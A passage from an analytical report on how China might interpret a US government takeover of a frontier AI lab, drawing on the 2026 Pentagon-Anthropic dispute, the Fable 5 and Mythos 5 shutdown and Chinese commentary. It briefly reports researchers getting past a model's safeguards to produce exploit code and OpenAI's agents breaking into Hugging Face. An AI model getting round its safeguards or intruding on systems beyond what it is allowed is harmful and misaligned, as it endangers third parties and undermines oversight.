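The Genesis order was public, so Li and Zhang could compare its Manhattan Project language with the budget, the deadlines and the terms for companies, and they found the language unimpressive. Readers at Fudan saw a national mobilization in the same text. Publishing the terms of a seizure would probably help Beijing judge it, but Chinese experts would still disagree with one another.

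Their doubts about Genesis might not apply to a seizure. Zhang dismissed the comparison because Washington did not own the technology, and a seizure would remove that objection. It could also weaken Li's point about companies that refuse to share, though not the points about power supply or the nature of AI.

Beijing's calm is also weak evidence because a program with no new money, no seized company and no stated interest in AGI was unlikely to cause panic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm response to Genesis was 95 percent likely if Beijing would also stay calm over a seizure, and 85 percent likely if it would answer a seizure with a crash program. An observer who began at even odds should then be only about 53 percent sure that Beijing would stay calm over a seizure.

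The commentators were also writing for publication, some of them in English for foreign readers. Chinese intelligence agencies may have told the leadership something different.

A secret takeover would pose a harder problem because a program like Genesis could hide it. Genesis already brings together government supercomputers, leading AI companies, weapons laboratories and rules for classified work. If officials quietly moved a lab's best model onto the platform, foreign satellite images would show more buildings and power lines, but a science program would need those too. Harris and Harris consider the electricity use impossible to hide, but it would reveal the size of the project and not its purpose.

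Chinese analysts could compare Genesis's computing power with what its 26 scientific challenges might plausibly need. They could also notice that well-known researchers had stopped publishing, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942 when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from Western journals. If they found a hidden takeover this way, they would have reason to doubt everything Washington had told them about Genesis, including the parts that were true.

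## Washington's orders to Anthropic in 2026 and how China read them

The Genesis Mission left every AI company in charge of its own models. In 2026 the US government went further with Anthropic. It tried to dictate how the armed forces could use the company's models, blacklisted Anthropic when the company refused, and then for 19 days controlled who could use its two newest products. Officials took no shares, model weights or data centres, so this was soft nationalization. But it is the closest thing so far to a seizure of a frontier lab, and Chinese commentators wrote about it at length.

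### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was a Pentagon contractor before Washington put it on a national-security blacklist. It won the contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first frontier model allowed on the government's classified networks, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked the company to drop both limits because it wanted to be free to use any AI it bought for any lawful purpose.

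On 23 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it comply and to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the armed forces needed Claude and the second that it was too dangerous for them to buy.

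Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's final offer on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, but gave his own department six months to replace it. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that neither of the laws Hegseth might have relied on allows so broad a demand. Hours after the announcement, American forces began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

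Anthropic sued, and by April a California court had temporarily blocked the ban. In *Anthropic Case Shows Two Contrary Visions for Governing AI*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Liang and Zhang (2026) reported that the judge saw signs of unconstitutional retaliation. But the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts split. In August the California court ruled one designation unconstitutional, while on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's claim that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

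### The order of 12 June

The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary reviews of new models, was much milder. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the order divided the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. Days later, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations, so foreign governments lost a public source of information on what American models can do.

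On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending software. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law, which officials had extended from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model.

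| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Hegseth summons Anthropic to the Pentagon |
| 27 February | Trump bans Anthropic from federal agencies; Hegseth announces the designation |
| 5 March | The designation becomes formal |
| By 11 April | A California court temporarily blocks the ban |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on early access to new models |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the option of a pause in AI development |
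| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| **12 June** | **The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; both models go offline** |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access returns |
| 25 September | An appeals court upholds one supply-chain designation |

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

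Trump's adviser David Sacks gave an account less flattering to Anthropic, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. He said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. The Center for AI Safety thinks the government's position has some merit, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards.

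Some reports mentioned another possible reason for the order, suspected Chinese access to the models. *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* (Siddiqui, 2026) repeats a claim that officials worried about a South Korean partner, SK Telecom, and its alleged ties to China. Some Americans thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for the February dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump and could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness. Analysts in Beijing are unlikely to have found the motive easier to identify than a former insider did.

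The government first cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. When it lifted the remaining controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his office had analysed and approved Fable 5 partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, a share of its computing power and an advance look at its threat reports. The safety dispute therefore brought the lab closer to the security agencies, and Lutnick described the outcome in terms of international competition.

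### What Chinese commentators concluded

State media often left the argument to university scholars. In March, Yang (2026) quoted Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in the *China Daily* article *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*. Jiang warned that the Pentagon's demands could feed a global arms race and force companies to put national security before ethics. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that punishing a company for its safeguards would teach other companies to put contracts first. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in the same newspaper after the June order, Wang and Zhang (2026) complained of Cold War tactics and called the attempt to restrict AI with export controls naive and futile.

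Many writers also enjoyed the irony of Washington treating Anthropic like Huawei. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models in 2025 and lobbied for tighter chip controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey of this commentary, finds behind the mockery a serious argument that companies that describe their technology as vital to national security give the state a reason to take control of it. The researcher Gao Lingyun called national security a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests. Washington had long warned that Beijing could compel Chinese companies to help its security services, and other commentators asked why anyone should trust American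 AI if Washington could do the same.

The technology press was more dramatic. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes the business site TMTPost, which predicted open conflict between Washington and Silicon Valley and thought the state would crush idealists who tried to balance commerce and ethics. Another site, 36Kr, noted that Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of copying its models on an industrial scale on the day of the Pentagon summons, and suspected the company of invoking the Chinese threat to win a contract dispute. Many observers added that China had settled years ago whether AI companies could set limits on military use, since no Chinese AI company had ever claimed that it could.

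The Atlantic Council found commentary on the dispute claiming both that American labs belong to a security state and that American governance is in disorder. These claims are hard to reconcile, and a Chinese official could draw either conclusion from the same news coverage. A security state with the best labs in the world is alarming, but a government that blacklists one of those labs, loses to it in one court and beats it in another looks less capable of running a crash program.

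Developers were more concerned about losing access. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but many Chinese engineers use Claude when they can get it. China AI Dispatch (2026), a newsletter, describes a busy discussion of the June order on V2EX, a programmers' forum, where one user wondered how Anthropic would identify foreigners inside the United States. The newsletter concludes that any Chinese company building on an American model now knows that Washington could revoke its access.

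Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, did not see Anthropic as hostile to China. It argued that Amodei fears highly capable AI in anyone's hands and worries mainly about its spread, rather than about any particular country. As evidence, the column pointed out that Anthropic had accused Chinese labs but had also refused the Pentagon, which a company that cared only about beating China would have had little reason to do.

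### A safety proposal seen from Fudan

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay warning that AI systems might come to design their own successors with little human involvement. It said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that leading labs in several countries would have to stop together, in a way that each could check.

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan examined the proposal on 17 June. Its analysis is good evidence of how Chinese specialists receive an American claim about safety, and it found several commercial motives:

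- Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. A reputation for safety would help the sale.
- The essay's evidence of danger was also evidence of a good product. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged as of May.
- A pause would keep newcomers out while Anthropic was near the top.
- Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause for six months.
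- Anthropic released Fable 5 only five days after the essay.

The centre also saw a strategic side. Anthropic's limits on military use mainly protect Americans. The *Financial Times* had reported that six Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations, and on 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements to run eight other companies' AI on its classified networks. As more of this work became secret, outsiders would find it harder to confirm that anyone had paused.

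The release of Fable 5 is weak evidence that Anthropic was insincere, because it had said from the start that stopping alone would achieve much less than stopping jointly, and a sincere company might have released the model too. The work for the NSA is harder to reconcile with a plea for joint restraint, at least for readers in China, whose networks the NSA attacks.

The centre even treats Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as brand-building, although Anthropic said that the blacklist would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. If a company's willingness to lose that much money is dismissed as marketing, few sacrifices could show that it is sincere. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because Yang reported that Claude topped Apple's App Store after the ban and cited reports that the company's revenue had jumped.

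Much of the centre's case came from Americans. It cites Sacks, who accused Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper open models; Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing"; and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the essay a bait and switch. A rival government can find reasons to distrust an American safety claim in what the claimant's competitors and critics publish.

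Two days earlier the centre had published *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), which examined an essay by Amodei on AI policy. The centre noted that he wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and read the essay as partly an attempt to repair relations with Trump. The June order came a day after the essay, and the centre took the order as proof that moving closer to the state does not protect a company from it. The scholar Yao Xu worked on both analyses, so the two are not independent.

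Neither analysis treats the June order as a serious attempt to slow AI down. That idea appears only at the end of the second, which jokes that Trump and Lutnick had perhaps read the pause proposal and decided to act in time. A government that seized a lab for safety would have no share sale to promote, but rivals would suspect it of the same strategic motives.

### Soft control that looks like militarization

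Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in The Cairo Review that the biggest danger is that China and the United States will misread each other. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon dispute and the engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will override a company's principles. American analysts see Beijing steering its labs and conclude that the labs are effectively state property. Each side mistakes the other's soft nationalization for hard militarization. Triolo thinks both are partly right but overlook that the two governments have the same problem, a technology that is at once a product, a scientific tool, a hazard and a military asset.

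He expected Beijing to treat the Fable 5 episode as further evidence that American labs, cloud companies and intelligence agencies work together, rather than mainly as a dispute about safety. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons make this worse. An American executive may use one to argue for caution, but a listener who assumes the labs and the government are closely connected may hear it as national policy.

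People outside the United States also suspect Chinese labs. ChinaTalk quotes a user of a Taiwanese stock-market forum who asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the Chinese army what it could not do with his model. He probably would not, but Triolo sees no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work. The question may therefore be a better guide to what Beijing could demand than to what it has done.

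The weak point in Triolo's argument is that some of the Chinese reading was correct. He cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, so a Chinese official who called that militarization was not mistaking soft control for something worse. This part of the problem is closer to Van Evera's spiral without misperception, so better explanations from Washington would do little to ease it.

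### How much the commentary reveals

Public commentary is a poor guide to what China's leaders think. Beijing has an interest in presenting American governance as chaotic and American military AI as dangerous, as the Atlantic Council observes. State media would probably have published similar articles whatever the leadership believed. *China Daily* is also written in English for foreigners. The Fudan analyses deserve somewhat more weight because they first appeared on the Chinese platform WeChat, but nobody outside the government knows whether officials read them or agreed.

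The questions that state media leave open may be more informative. In February 2025 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, ran an article by the scholar Zhu Qichao that asked who should be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, without settling the question. ChinaTalk reads its publication as a sign that decision-makers still considered the subject open to debate. By the same reasoning, it may matter that commentators mostly treated the June order as a restriction on foreigners and not as the start of an American crash program. If the leadership had seen it as the start of a crash program and wanted the country to prepare, state media would probably have said so more plainly, but the coverage would have looked much the same if the leadership held that view and wanted to keep it quiet.

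Li Yan, the scholar at a state-linked Beijing institute who had played down the Genesis Mission, seems to have been more troubled by a private company's new model than by that government program. On 4 June 2026, eight days before the export order, Li (2026) warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few companies might intensify geopolitical competition.

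### What Chinese companies and officials did

Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, used the shutdown to promote its GLM-5.2 model. It released the model with a statement that frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people, and its shares rose more than 30 percent on Monday 15 June, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. But Zhipu was already sending the model to paying customers on 13 June, the day after the order. No lab can train a frontier model in a day, so the order could only have affected how Zhipu advertised the model. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, had also released Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 Code by then.

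Chinese labs release models so often that some releases will follow any American action by chance, so a new Chinese model in June is almost no evidence of a response. Duffy counted five major releases in the month before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. If releases came at random at that rate, about 70 percent of weeks would include at least one, as would more than 95 percent of 19-day periods, the length of the shutdown.

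The commercial effects are also hard to isolate. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, expected Chinese labs to gain customers. Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, in the week of the order, but most of that week had passed before the order came. Marcus predicted that the order would also convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China, which would help Beijing even without a program to attract them.

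Chinese officials did little in public. The industry ministry published a plan that week for using AI in telecommunications through 2028, but the plan listed more than 30 intended uses and must have been in preparation for some time. The state news agency, Xinhua, covered the end of the controls in five sentences and offered no opinion (*Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)). There was no public sign of emergency spending or of a state takeover of Chinese labs. However, nineteen days is a short time to look for such measures, and a government might keep them secret, as Stalin did with his crash program.

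### South Korea and Japan

The order took more access away from American allies than from China, because the allies had more to begin with. Institutions in about 15 countries, including South Korea and Japan, could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing software flaws.

On 14 June, South Korea's science ministry was still asking Anthropic what had happened, according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"* (서, 2026). This suggests that Washington had not briefed an ally whose companies were using the model. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to develop its own foundation model and use its position in the chip industry as leverage. *美가 끊자 흔들린 AI 생태계···다시 불붙은 '소버린 AI'* (유, 2026) described a growing view that AI is no longer just a private technology but a strategic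 state asset. Sung Kim, founder of the Korean AI company Upstage, wanted the country to advance its own technology as quickly as possible, though his company would benefit.

South Korea already had a state-backed competition to build national models, so the order strengthened an existing policy. Still, the talk in Seoul came closer to the response Americans fear from Beijing than any public statement by Chinese officials did.

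Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Within two weeks OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so changing suppliers would not have freed Japan from decisions made in Washington.

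## Whether a takeover would tell Beijing anything new

Chinese officials may have taken the June order so calmly because they learned nothing from it. If Beijing already assumes that American labs serve the American state, a formal seizure would only confirm that. But governments rarely take over famous companies without a pressing reason, so Beijing could still infer from a seizure that Washington was in a hurry, had seen a capability that no company had announced, or was getting ready for war.

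### How far one event can move a belief

Under Bayes' rule, both arguments can be right about different people. The odds a person should give an explanation after the news are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the news is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose an official in Beijing is 80 percent sure that the leading American labs are in effect a military project, which is odds of 4 to 1. The official thinks Washington could run such a project through contracts without owning the labs, and so considers a takeover only 1.5 times as likely if they are a military project as if they are not. A takeover would therefore raise the official's odds to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. A colleague who thinks of the labs as businesses starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. This colleague can think of few non-military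 reasons to seize a company, and so considers a takeover four times as likely if the labs are a military project. A takeover would raise the colleague's estimate to 50 percent.

| Belief before the takeover | After it, if the ratio is 1.5 | After it, if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 27 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| 80 percent | 86 percent | 94 percent |

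These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. People who disagree about what Beijing would learn from a seizure can accept the arithmetic, because they disagree about the starting point and the ratio.

Even a big change of mind might not change policy. Suppose Beijing would start a crash program only if it was at least 60 percent sure that the labs were a military project. The colleague would still advise against one after moving 30 points, while the first official would have advised starting one before the takeover. China does not seem to have a crash program for superintelligence. Either its leaders are starting from well below 80 percent confidence, or they already believe the labs are a military project and something else is holding them back, such as doubt about superintelligence or a shortage of chips.

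In the second case, the alarming inference would be about timing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an American lab is within a year of superintelligence, and that a takeover is five times as likely if one is than if none is. A takeover would then raise its estimate to about 36 percent. That ratio depends partly on Washington's past conduct. In June it controlled two models for 19 days over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, and President Trump has wanted stakes in AI companies for the money. The more reasons an American government has for seizing a lab, the less any one seizure reveals. With a ratio of two, Beijing's estimate would rise only to about 18 percent.

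### Reasons to put the starting point high or low

Even before a takeover, a Chinese analyst could argue from public information that frontier AI is becoming an American strategic weapons project. In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes this perception in China and lists events that have strengthened it: a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in its 2023 order on AI, and the heads of leading labs put advanced AI in the same class of risk as nuclear weapons.

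American chip policy supports the same conclusion. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* reconstructs the reasoning behind it. If superintelligence was a few years off and only American firms had the best chips, a blockade could let those firms develop it first and give the United States a permanent military and economic advantage. This thinking led to tighter chip controls in 2023 and a broader rule in January 2025, which the Trump administration repealed that May. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general worry about the misuse of AI narrowed to a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. Officials then combined help for American companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China down. Anthropic has published its own account of what would keep America ahead.

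Some Chinese writing suggests that Beijing does not firmly assume the labs are already arms of the American state. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") (Zhong Yan, 2026), a July commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, discusses the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It blames an American policy that leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. A writer who thought the labs were arms of the Pentagon would be unlikely to complain that Washington left them to the market. This is only modest evidence, though, because a propagandist might still accuse the labs of serving the Pentagon on another occasion.

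In a *People's Daily* dialogue (人民日报, 2026), by contrast, the interviewer, Peng Fei, said that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed. Peng spoke of countries and companies as competitors in the same race, which is closer to the 80 percent view. The AI researcher Zeng Yi answered that humanity had to keep AI from turning into an arms race and that going a little slower was better than rushing.

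Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, have tried to dissuade Chinese readers from the most alarming comparison, which likens AI to nuclear technology. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), they argue that it hides how differently the two technologies work and reduces the world to a Cold War contest between two players, leaving out everyone else. An official who took their advice would be slower to see a seized lab as a new Manhattan Project. But they wrote the paper because scholars and policymakers keep making the comparison, and an official in a hurry might well make it too.

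### What Chinese leaders and labs want from AGI

Beijing's estimate of how close superintelligence is depends on whether its leaders think about superintelligence at all. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that they have been working towards AGI for years. China's 2017 national plan for AI included the theory of general AI among its research goals. In October 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter uncharted areas of AI. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI, and that August's "AI+" policy set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson sees spreading AI through the economy and pushing the frontier as parts of the same plan.

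Johnson shows that the Chinese state wants very capable AI, but his evidence that it wants AGI in the sense used in San Francisco is weaker. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and the passages he quotes from the AI+ policy are about scientific models, software agents and new kinds of company. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. It probably has that meaning in one of Johnson's examples, a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies with applications of the technology.

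Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?"), published in a Party magazine in June, gives the opposite impression. Yang called AI a tool of production that extends human abilities, and denied that people want to create a separate mind. Yang also warned that panic about machines replacing humans, and blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgment. A leadership that thought this way would see a seized American lab as a valuable means of production.

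The official tone became more negative later in the year. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, one of them a threat to the regime. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

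On 16 November, *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may still be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article did not call for slowing down.

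The article affects the likelihood ratio even if it changed no policy. An official who had never heard of an intelligence explosion could not take a seizure as a sign of one. Steve Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race among the Chinese officials and researchers he met in 2024, and they may not have heard of the idea. An official who reads *Qiushi* in late 2026 has read about it, and could reasonably wonder after a seizure whether Washington had seen an intelligence explosion begin.

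Chinese lab leaders are more openly ambitious. Johnson quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Much of the talk in 2026 has been about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of developing AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers in June as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie thinks it is a critical path to AGI but also a danger to human oversight (*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Levi Li, 2026). Researchers from leading universities and technology companies have mapped out five stages towards self-improving AI in a report called *The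 Last AI Built by Humans* (reported in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, CNA, 2026).

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In other words, they expect AI to match people but have not absorbed the idea that something far more capable might follow soon after. This may be right, though Wu's remark doesn't fit it, and executives who need investors would talk ambitiously whatever they believed.

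Outside experts disagree about whether this is a race to superintelligence. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, thinks both governments almost certainly regard leadership in AGI as critical to national security. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions Washington's belief that it has a finish line and that the first to cross it gains a permanent advantage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of industry constraints and partly because Beijing's policy has a different focus.

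Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) after noticing that people in the American AI industry often disclaimed expertise on China, then defended a strategy that depended on what China would do. The usual claim had been that China was not "AGI-pilled". That claim is harder to defend for Chinese labs now than it was in 2024. The public record suggests that China's leadership wants powerful general models and worries about losing control of them, but has not visibly organised a sprint to build them.

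### How Beijing controls its own labs

Chinese officials probably judge Washington's relations with its labs partly by Beijing's relations with Chinese labs. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, sums up the Chinese system with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations and data centres together, moves computing to western provinces with cheap electricity, and guarantees a market for Chinese chips. Private companies then compete to build the models.

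Triolo calls this state steering. He says Beijing is building a "strategic exoskeleton" around its labs. State-owned companies put up large computing platforms, ministries set standards and require model evaluations, and procurement draws companies into national projects.

Beijing's steering still leaves Chinese AI companies room to argue. In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang, argued publicly that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). At the time, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, whose weights anyone can download. Zhipu makes such models, so Tang was defending its business as well as a principle.

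Triolo names five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures against its own labs:

- A lab or model becomes indispensable to the state but its owners resist guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model contributes to a serious accident or political crisis, such as a major cyberattack, large-scale unrest or a flow of information that the censors cannot stop.
- China faces war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its supply of computing power.
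- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Beijing loses control over computing, perhaps because its labs come to depend on foreign data centres or foreign capital.

Beijing might see a seizure as proof that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold. Triolo considers that condition perhaps the most important.

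Because Beijing prefers to steer its labs rather than own them, an American seizure could alarm it more. Soviet officers misjudged American biological research because they assumed that American journals worked like Soviet ones. A Chinese official who regards formal takeover as a last resort might similarly assume that Washington does too, and conclude that there was an emergency. So an official who already thought it likely that American labs serve the state could learn almost nothing about that from a seizure, but still be badly frightened by its timing.

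### What a takeover would add to espionage

Harris and Harris believe that China already spies on all the leading American AI labs. If so, a seizure could hardly prompt it to start. In 2025, Recorded Future expected China to keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent in its pursuit of AGI. Both have reasons to stress the threat, since Harris and Harris are arguing for a national project and Recorded Future sells security services. Still, it would be strange if Chinese intelligence had ignored the companies that American officials talk about most.

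A takeover would change which methods of obtaining the lab's technology worked. The cheapest is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of this in February. Distillation requires only an account, so guards and security clearances would not stop it. If the government took the model off the market, distillation would stop at once, at least for new models. Chinese labs would then lose that help, and Beijing would have more reason to go after the weights themselves, or the people who know how to produce them.

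A takeover could make it easier or harder for Beijing to recruit the lab's researchers. Yu reports that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China. Washington would probably refuse clearances to many of those working at a seized lab, and some might go to a Chinese company, where their knowledge would be useful even if they stole nothing. Those who stayed would be watched much more closely, as would anyone who tried to approach them.

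Spying also affects how much Beijing would learn from the takeover. Triolo allows that classified information might have supported the suspicion in June that Chinese users had gained access to Mythos, but thinks it unlikely that this was the main reason for the order. If Chinese specialists did use the model, they could judge its abilities directly. They would then learn little about it from a seizure of Anthropic, and would worry only about something newer they had not seen.

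A well-informed government might therefore stay calm at first. It would know from its last good reports from inside the lab whether there had been a breakthrough. But new guards might cut off those reports, and after six months the old reports would be a poor guide to a field that moves this fast. Beijing could then grow more frightened even if Washington did nothing more.

More spying need not lead to a crash program. Stalin's agents followed the Manhattan Project for nearly four years before he ordered a crash program of his own, and good reports from a foreign project can make it easier to wait. Sealing a lab completely would protect its secrets, but if Washington wanted Beijing to stay calm, it could also cut off reports that help Beijing wait.

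### Whether chips leave room for a crash program

A crash program needs money, people, electricity and chips. Beijing could assign the money and people within weeks. By Yu's account, China has twice the energy capacity of the United States, so electricity is unlikely to hold the program back. Chips are much harder to get. Yu finds that imported ones still dominate the upper end of Chinese computing, and Yang Jianlei admits that China has not fundamentally changed its dependence on others for high-end training chips. Yang's admission carries more weight because it appeared in a Party magazine. Anthropic, which has lobbied for the export controls, calls them incredibly successful.

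China's shortage of computing power would not rule out one very large training run. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power, its leading lab uses 5 of them to train a model that reaches AGI, and China has 10 units in total. If Beijing learned how the model was made and put all 10 units into one run, that run would be twice the size of the American one. These numbers are invented, and the comparison overstates what China could do, because its chips are spread over many sites and come from several makers, so engineers would struggle to use them as one machine. The American government could also pool chips, perhaps through a seizure. If it put 20 units into the next run, China's 10-unit run would be half as large.

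Pooling chips for a giant training run would also take them away from factories, hospitals and companies' customers, where the AI+ policy is meant to put AI. A leadership that saw AI mainly as a tool for the economy would be giving up a benefit it valued to pursue superintelligence, which it might not believe in. Beijing would probably accept that trade only if it thought superintelligence was close.

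Yang Jianlei hopes China can get around the problem by giving up the Western habit of piling up chips and power in favour of more efficient methods. He argues, much as Marshal Nie Rongzhen did when the Soviets withheld their technology in 1960, that outside pressure often stimulates invention. But a government can't count on a breakthrough by a deadline, and Yang concedes that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding new ones.

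Scarce chips make theft more attractive than a crash program, because copying a model's weights avoids the computation needed to train it. Beijing would still need chips to run the stolen model, and many more to run thousands of copies on research, but it could start with the chips it had. So for the first year or so after a seizure, the most likely hostile response is probably a greater effort to steal weights and methods, along with more spending on chip factories that would help only later.

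Beijing could respond to a seizure through talks, which require no chips. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. If Washington seized a lab while those guardrails were still undefined, Beijing could ask for an explanation through the same channel. It could also decide that Trump had been stalling.

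## What formal race models say about knowing a rival's capabilities

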